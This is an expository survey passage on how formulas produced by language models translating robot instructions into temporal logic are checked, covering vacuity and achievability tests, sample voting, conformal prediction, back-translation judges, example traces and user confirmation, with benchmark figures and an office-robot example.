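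Redundancy is common in human specifications. Fisman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a real hardware block in which nine of the 17 formulas were redundant. They caution that a redundant formula is not always a mistake. For example, different people may have written the requirements for the busy and idle modes, and may want to keep them separate in case one changes later.

They also describe a more aggressive variant, which flags a formula whenever a harder version of it is achievable. This could help find formulas that are too weak, but it would also flag many good ones. For example, "Go to the lab or the office" becomes F (lab ∨ office). The harder version, F lab, is usually achievable, so the formula would be flagged even though the user meant to leave the choice to the robot.

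### Two users and one formula

All of these checks have the same limit as an optimizer, because they do not receive the user's sentence either. Each check takes a formula and a model of the environment and returns "accept" or "reject". Suppose one user means φ and another means ψ, where the two formulas are not equivalent and both are satisfiable, achievable and non-vacuous. If the translator writes φ for both users, a check receives the same formula and model each time and returns the same answer. It therefore either accepts the second user's mistranslation or rejects the first user's correct translation.

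A check that answers at random does no better. If it accepts φ with probability *a*, it misses the second user's error with probability *a* and blocks the first user's correct formula with probability 1 − *a*. These two probabilities always add up to 1. More computing power or a better model of the building does not change this.

In the two-route building, suppose the first user wants the robot to keep off a newly cleaned rug, and the second wants it to keep off the wet floor. The translator writes F lab ∧ G ¬rug for both. The formula parses, and both it and its negation are satisfiable. The short route achieves it. The replacement test yields only contradictions, so it reports no vacuity. F lab excludes waiting forever and G ¬rug excludes the long route, so neither part is redundant. The formula matches what the first user wanted, but it makes the second user's robot cross the wet floor.

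F lab ∧ G ¬wet would pass the same checks, with the two routes exchanged. Nothing in the formulas or the floor plan favours one over the other. The word "wet" in the second user's sentence does, but a check would need that sentence as input to use it.

The argument depends on the assumption that a user might want either formula. The earlier checks work because they catch formulas that users are unlikely to want. Almost nobody wants the robot to reach the lab and never be in the lab, so a system loses nothing by rejecting F lab ∧ G ¬lab. People also seldom ask for something that is bound to happen anyway, or add a condition that makes no difference. The checks therefore rely on an assumption about what users mean, but one that holds for nearly everybody.

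The proof does not show how many real errors are undetectable without knowing what the user meant. In Quansah and Bonnah's test, most of the outputs with the wrong meaning passed the parser and the checks for contradictions and tautologies. Those checks did not use a model of an environment, so achievability and path checks might have caught more.

### Typical requests and house rules

One could object that a system can know much more about its users than that they want something possible. An office robot might have access to thousands of earlier instructions and to the building's rules, if there are any. A formula that banned rugs would look odd if nearly everyone else had asked about wet floors.

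This is true, and it doesn't contradict the proof, because the record and the rules are additional inputs that carry information about intent. *LTLGuard* provides such information by showing the model stored pairs of sentences and formulas that resemble the new requirement. On a benchmark of 36 hard requirements, 15 had the same template as a stored example. With those examples in the store, 75.0% of the translations matched the experts' interpretation, compared with 50.0% without them.

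One of those requirements was "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." It can mean that *a* and *b* are not both true, or that neither is. The model chose the first reading, which was the benchmark's, when the store contained a matching example, and the second when it didn't. When the researchers changed the formula stored with the example, the model's translation changed with it. A store of typical requests therefore leads the model to the typical reading, even when a particular user means something else.

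Suppose that out of 1,000 instructions, 980 concern wet floors and 20 concern rugs, and that the translator confuses the two in 1% of cases. It would produce about 30 formulas that ban the rug, about 10 of them wrong and 20 correct. A check that rejected all 30 as atypical would catch the 10 errors but also block 20 legitimate requests. A check that replaced the rug with the puddle would be worse, because it would turn the 20 correct formulas into silent errors. Asking the user about these formulas is reasonable, because about one in three is wrong, compared with about 1% of all translations.

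House rules have the same weakness. A rule that the robot must never drive onto wet floor catches the lost negation in F lab ∧ F wet. It also rejects the correct formula when a caretaker wants the robot to drive into a puddle and photograph a leak. If the translator gets the caretaker's request wrong and sends the robot along a dry route, the formula satisfies the rule and the check misses the error. Rules and typical patterns are most reliable for ordinary requests, so a user with an unusual request depends on the translator to get it right.

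The table lists the main kinds of error and the checks that can find them using only the formula, a model of the environment and any other formal requirements.

| Error | Check that finds it | What remains silent |
|---|---|---|
| Broken grammar: F lab ∧ G | Parser | Every wrong formula that parses |
| Contradiction: F lab ∧ G ¬lab | Satisfiability | Contradictions that arise only on finite traces, if the checker assumes infinite ones |
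| Tautology: F lab ∨ G ¬lab | Satisfiability of the negation | Formulas that are always true only in this building |
| Lost negation: F lab ∧ F wet | Conflict with a stated rule, or achievability if the robot cannot reach any wet floor | The error in a building with a puddle and no such rule |
| Extra demand: F lab ∧ G ¬wet ∧ G ¬rug | Achievability or realizability | Extra demands that the robot can meet, such as F G lab |
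| Condition that never arises: G (request → F grant) without requests | Replacement test | Conditions that arise but are too narrow |
| Requirement already met: F lab ∧ F ¬wet | Test of whether every path satisfies the conjunct | Weak requirements that still exclude some path |
| Redundant part: F lab ∧ (¬wet U lab) | Inherent vacuity | The same gap without the redundancy |
| Ban that ends too early: ¬wet U lab | None, if the robot can reach the lab by a dry route and a wet one | The wet way home |
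| Wrong object: F lab ∧ G ¬rug | None, if the robot can avoid the rug but need not | The walk through the puddle |

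## Checking the formula against the instruction

A formula that ends a ban too early or bans the wrong object can pass every check that doesn't use the instruction. Finding these errors requires comparing the formula with what the user said or meant. A program can do this if it receives the user's sentence, and users can do it if they understand the formula. Unlike a parser, either checker can accept a mistranslation or reject a good translation.

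### What an imperfect checker lets through

Suppose 30 of every 100 translations are wrong, and a checker rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the good ones. It accepts 6 wrong formulas and 63 good ones, so about 9% of the accepted formulas are wrong.

This calculation is sensitive to the catch rate. If the checker is a language model similar to the translator, the two may misread the same sentences. Suppose shared misreadings cut the catch rate to 40%. The checker then accepts 18 wrong formulas along with the 63 good ones, so about 22% of those it accepts are wrong. It may still look useful to its operators, because 12 of the 19 formulas it rejects are wrong.

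The table adds a second checker with the original rates. In both of these rows, it rejects a further 10% of the good formulas.

| Checking | Wrong formulas accepted | Good formulas accepted | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| One checker, catches 80% | 6 | 63 | 9% |
| One checker, catches 40% | 18 | 63 | 22% |
| Two checkers with independent errors | 1.2 | 56.7 | 2% |
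| Two checkers that miss the same errors | 6 | 56.7 | 10% |

A second checker that misses the same errors as the first makes the result slightly worse, because it only removes good formulas.

### Voting among sampled formulas

A simple way to use the sentence again is to translate it many times and take a vote. Wu, Xiong and colleagues, in *SELP*, do this for commands to drones and robot arms:

1. The system replaces the names of places and objects with letters.
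2. A language model explains and paraphrases the command 20 times.
3. A second model, which Wu and colleagues trained for translation, writes ten formulas for each paraphrase, 200 in all.
4. Spot sorts the formulas into groups of equivalent ones.
5. The system uses a formula from the largest group.

The fourth step lets formulas that look different but mean the same thing count as votes for the same answer. In one example, the command is "Once you've visited A, the following step requires you to visit B." Most of the paraphrases shown keep this as a standing rule, and their formulas contain G (A → X B). One paraphrase turns it into an instruction to visit A and then B, which leads to F (A ∧ F B). The vote discards this formula, which would force the robot to go to A even though the user only said what to do if it went there.

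Voting removed more than half of the errors on each of four test sets:

| Test set | Correct without voting | Correct with voting |
|---|---|---|
| OSM, crowdsourced | 92.7% | 96.6% |
| Cleanup World, crowdsourced | 91.0% | 96.0% |
| Drone navigation, generated from formulas | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| Tabletop manipulation, generated from formulas | 87.4% | 95.2% |

The remaining errors can affect the robot's behaviour. In SELP, a language model writes the plan step by step, and an automaton built from the winning formula blocks any step that would make the formula impossible to satisfy. On 500 drone tasks, every plan visited the required rooms, but 24 broke a rule on the way, so only 95.2% satisfied the task's specification. Wu and colleagues do not explain these failures, but mistranslation is the most likely cause because the automaton enforces the translated formula.

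### Why agreement does not show correctness

Wu and colleagues justify voting by arguing that a majority vote can give high confidence if the model is more than 50% accurate. This would be true if every sample had the same chance of being correct, independently of the others. If that chance were 60%, the probability that most of 200 samples were correct would be above 99%.

A model's accuracy is an average over commands, and all the samples for one command come from the same sentence. Suppose that 80 of 100 commands are easy, and the model translates them correctly in 90% of samples. The other 20 contain "unless", which it gets right in only 20% of samples, and otherwise it always writes the same wrong formula. Its average accuracy is 76%. Choosing the most common formula for each command raises this to about 80%, because the model then gets nearly all the easy commands right and nearly all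 the "unless" commands wrong. For those 20 commands, voting is worse than taking a single sample, which would be right 20% of the time. The errors are also hard to detect from the level of agreement, since 80% of samples agree on the wrong formulas and 90% on the right ones.

Repeated sampling therefore measures how consistently a model reads a sentence, and a model can consistently misread one, as most of Newcomb and Ochoa's models did with the manual-override requirement.

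*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is. GPT-5.2 translated each instruction five times into Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which adds time intervals to the temporal operators. The translations were wrong 77.8% of the time when the five samples disagreed, and still wrong 37.5% of the time when they agreed. The paper's calibration figures imply that about 27% of all translations were unanimous and wrong, which is more than half of all the errors.

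Some of these errors may be differences of interpretation. In the benchmark, 114 instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas. In another case, the instruction says that prop_2 must follow from prop_1 and that "this scenario has to always hold" from 3 to 12 time units. GPT-5.2 applied the interval to the whole rule, while the reference applies it to prop_2 each time prop_1 holds, and either reading is defensible. The benchmark's equivalence test also recognises only certain kinds of rewriting, so it may count some correct formulas as wrong.

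### Asking for help when the model is uncertain

Conformal prediction turns a rough measure of confidence, such as agreement among samples, into a rule with a statistical guarantee. The system records the confidence score of the correct formula for each instruction in a calibration set, where the correct formulas are known. It then sets a threshold low enough to keep the correct formula for, say, 95% of the set, with a small adjustment for the set's size. For a new instruction, it keeps every formula that scores above the threshold. If the new instruction comes from the same source as the calibration set, there is at least a 95% probability that the correct formula is among those kept.

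Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, apply this to a formula that the system builds one operator or proposition at a time:

1. GPT-4o proposes the next piece ten times. The share of samples that give an answer is the model's confidence in it, with synonyms such as "box" and "package" counted together.
2. The system keeps the answers above the threshold. If only one remains, it becomes part of the formula.
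3. If several remain, a second model, DeepSeek v3, goes through the same procedure, and the system keeps the answers that pass for both models.
4. If there is still a choice, the user makes it. If the correct piece is missing, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

A formula is wrong if any piece of it is wrong, so calibration uses the lowest confidence that either model assigned to a correct piece at any step.

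In the main test, the success rates were close to the targets. Another test used thresholds calibrated on delivery and transport tasks for unfamiliar tasks, such as relaying messages or greeting people.

| Target success rate | Familiar tasks: success | Familiar tasks: user asked | Unfamiliar tasks: success | Unfamiliar tasks: user asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
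| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

By comparison, GPT-4o had a success rate of 87.4% when it always used its most frequent answer and never asked for help. The second model also saves users a lot of work. Without it, the system had to ask them for help with 30% to 36.5% of the formulas.

The guarantee does not apply to unfamiliar tasks. The system failed on 15% to 20% of them but asked the user about no more than 6%, so most of the extra failures came without a request for help.

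The guarantee also assumes that users choose the correct piece whenever the system offers it. They may have to decide between F and G in a half-finished formula, and Greenman and colleagues' surveys suggest that many people would choose wrongly.

"Correct" here means correct according to whoever prepared the calibration set. One command tells the robot to avoid region 5 "until you reach street 4 while delivering pass 4" from a house to an office. This could mean that the delivery can happen at any time, or only after the robot reaches street 4. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first reading and count the second as an error. A user who meant the second would get the wrong formula, and the system would record a success. Sundarsingh and colleagues acknowledge that translations may be less accurate if the people who calibrate the system and those who use it interpret instructions differently.

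Even when all these assumptions hold, the guarantee is an average over instructions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 typical instructions contain "unless", and a system mistranslates all 50 but translates the rest correctly. It meets a 95% target, but a user who says "unless" gets a wrong formula every time.

The published success rates combine two kinds of failure. In one, the user stops the translation and knows that it failed. In the other, a wrong piece is the only one above the threshold, so the system adds it without asking anyone, which can produce a silent error.

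Most of the models' mistakes were misplaced parentheses. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote

F (monument_3 ∧ photo) ∧ G monument_3

instead of F (monument_3 ∧ photo ∧ G monument_3). The wrong formula requires the robot to be at the monument from the first step. It is too strong, so a planner would report failure for a robot that starts anywhere else. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. In F (lab ∧ G ¬wet), the parenthesis closes too late, and the office robot may wade to the lab.

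### Withholding doubtful formulas

Wang, Luo and colleagues leave the translator unchanged and decide only whether to accept its formula. They give equal weight to two signals. The first is disagreement among the five samples. The second comes from having GPT-5.2 turn the formula back into English and GPT-5.4 rate how well the English version matches the instruction. They then use a calibration set to find the most lenient threshold that keeps accepted errors within a set limit.

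The budget is a share of all instructions, including those for which the system withholds the formula. With a budget of 10%, the system accepted 34.7% of the STL translations. If it used the whole budget, it would accept about 35 formulas for every 100 instructions, and 10 of those formulas, or about 29%, would be wrong. This is still better than accepting everything, since nearly half of GPT-5.2's translations were wrong. But a user who took the 10% as the chance that an accepted formula is wrong would be far too confident.

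The difference is small with a better translator. For a logic of spatial relations, the system accepted 88.9% of the translations from a specially trained model, and at most about 11% of those would be wrong on average.

For LTL, GPT-5.2's error rates were between 50% and 65%. When Wang, Luo and colleagues calibrated on all the LTL instructions together, no threshold met the 10% budget, and the system withheld every formula.

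They also tested whether the combined signal, given a right and a wrong translation, rates the wrong one as more suspicious. For LTL formulas with four or more propositions, it did so 81% of the time. For formulas with at most two propositions, like the office robot's, the figure was only 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Almost all the errors in these short formulas were confused operators or wrong scope, which turn "always" into "eventually" or end a ban too early. The signal probably does worse here because a short formula reads plausibly with its operators in either arrangement.

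The system also tries to recognise unfamiliar instructions before translating them. It compares a numerical representation of each instruction with those of known instructions and defers the instruction if the distance is too large. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested this filter on instructions that were simpler or more complex than those in the calibration set. It reduced the rate of accepted errors in five of six tests. In the sixth, the new instructions looked too much like the familiar ones for the filter to help.

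### Turning the formula back into English

Comparing a back-translation with the instruction is more useful if the model that writes the back-translation has not seen the instruction. A model that has just been given "always keep off the wet floor" may describe the formula that way even if the formula means something else. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the work between two models. The first describes the formal text in English without seeing the requirement. The second compares that description with the requirement, and in the best-performing version it does not see the formal text.

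For the office robot, the first model might describe F lab ∧ F ¬wet as "The robot reaches the lab at some point, and at some point it is not on wet floor." The second model then only has to detect the difference between "at some point" and "always".

The test set has 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts. The formal texts are contracts for Dafny programs and theorem statements for the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, so the results may not carry over to temporal logic or PDDL. Amster and colleagues took most of the wrong pairs from existing benchmarks or made them by editing correct ones, for example by negating a statement or changing a number. About a third of all pairs contain harmless rewrites, so a judge cannot score well just by spotting edits.

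The score is the average of the share of good pairs that a judge accepts and the share of bad pairs that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, *claimcheck* scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, depending on the language. A single request that showed the same model both texts scored between 79.6% and 84.0%. Adding a list of harmless rewrites and common errors to that request raised the range to between 83.0% and 88.9%.

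Hiding the requirement from the first model seems to matter. When that model could see it, the share of bad pairs caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

However, most of the gain over the single request with the list comes from accepting more good pairs. The table uses the published rates for two of the languages and again assumes that 30% of translations are wrong.

| Language and method | Bad pairs caught | Good pairs rejected | Wrong share of accepted |
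|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, single request with list | 95.9% | 29.5% | 2.4% |
| Lean, *claimcheck* | 88.4% | 12.6% | 5.4% |
| Dafny, single request with list | 92.3% | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| Dafny, *claimcheck* | 94.5% | 8.3% | 2.5% |

On Dafny, *claimcheck* lets through a smaller share of wrong statements than the single request and raises fewer false alarms. On Lean, it also raises fewer false alarms but lets through about twice the share of wrong statements, so a team mainly worried about silent errors might prefer the single request for Lean.

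Real mistranslations may also be harder to catch than these edits, because plain negations, the easiest kind to spot, make up 92% of the bad pairs in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison from the Mathesis project, which used Lean statements written by models and labelled by hand. In that comparison, back-translation had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.65, while direct judging had 0.85.

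Back-translation also does not prevent the judge from misreading the requirement. GPT-4o's mistranslation of the aerospace requirement with "unless" could be translated back as "While two modules are in use and neither exit event has happened, the angle is the weighted average." A judge that interprets "unless" as GPT-4o did will conclude that this sentence means the same as the original.

### How model judges have improved

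Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2WORLD*, found that a language model was poor at judging PDDL domain files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the files, and a language model and human annotators independently checked the action descriptions for errors. Cohen's kappa between the model and the annotators was 0.10, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each side had found errors in half of the items, they would have agreed on 55% of them.

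Amster and colleagues give results for four more recent judges. In the two-step version in this table, the judge also receives the formal text, which made Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly less accurate than it was in the version above. The ranges cover the four formal languages.

| Judge | Single request without list | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning mode off | 54.7–75.1% | 77.9–83.8% |
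| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.7–69.0% | 82.0–87.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6–84.0% | 83.5–91.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4–94.8% | 92.8–96.1% |

With a single request, DeepSeek V4 Pro is still close to guessing on Lean, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scores about 95%. The two-step method helps the weaker judges most. None of these tests used PDDL, so they do not show how well these models would judge the domain files that the 2025 judge failed on.

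### Repairing planning files

A system can also try to repair a faulty file instead of rejecting it. Hu and colleagues let models use error messages from a syntax checker to correct the PDDL domains they had written. With up to three attempts, the share of GPT-4o mini's files that passed the checker rose from 48.5% to 72.3%. But most of the errors the researchers found by hand were missing preconditions or effects, which a syntax checker does not report.

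Actions that fail in the environment can reveal some translation errors, such as the swapped blocks in Huang and Zhang's stacking problems. Repairs based on these failures can make the description of the actions more accurate. They do not help when the goal omits the ban on wet floors, because the agent can cross the puddle without any action failing.

### Testing the formula on example traces

Example traces can be used to check a formula without relying on a judge's reading of it. English and colleagues supply two traces with every formula in their benchmark, one that should satisfy it and one that should violate it. They suggest that a system with such traces could grade its own translations without a human auditor. A formula that gives the wrong answer on a correctly labelled trace must be wrong.

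How much a pair of traces can reveal depends on which traces are chosen. The eight wrong versions of the robot's formula in the table of walks, in the section on silent errors, illustrate this. Walk A, the dry trip to the lab and back out, is the trace that should pass.

| Trace that should fail | Wrong formulas that pass both tests |
|---|---|
| Walk B, wet on the way home | F (lab ∧ G ¬wet) |
| Walk E, wet on the way there | ¬wet U lab |
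| "Still", never goes to the lab | F lab ∧ F ¬wet; ¬wet U lab; F (lab ∧ G ¬wet); F lab ∧ G ¬rug |

Using walks A, B and E together catches all eight but still misses F lab ∧ G ¬wet ∧ G ¬rug, because none of the three walks touches the rug. Some wrong formulas will agree with all the examples, however many one adds.

Somebody also has to label the traces. In the benchmark, the labels come from templates that match the reference formulas, but a user's robot has no reference formulas. If a language model labels the traces after reading the instruction, it may repeat the translator's misreading.

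Users can label the traces themselves without learning any logic. ARTEMIS, a system that Amster and colleagues mention, has users accept or reject traces on which possible translations differ. For the office robot, the sampled formulas might include both F lab ∧ G ¬wet and ¬wet U lab. Walk B satisfies only the second, so the system could ask, "May the robot cross the wet floor on its way home?" This works when voting produces at least two groups and one of them is correct. If all the samples share the same mistake, the system has no second formula to compare and can't generate the question.

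### Asking the user to confirm

In Bayat and colleagues' pipeline, fixed rules translate the formula into English for the user to confirm. The translation therefore cannot leave out a clause or improve on the formula, as a language model's description might. The user also knows what the instruction was supposed to mean, so the proof that some errors are undetectable without that knowledge does not apply to this check.

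The user still has to notice the error. An English version of ¬wet U lab would probably read "not on wet floor until in the lab", which sounds reasonable to someone thinking about the trip there. English generated by rules also becomes hard to follow as formulas get longer.

Confirmation can also miss grounding errors. If the system has tied *wet* to the wrong corridor, the English version still reads "wet floor", and the user will confirm it. To catch that error, the system would have to show the user the corridor on a map.
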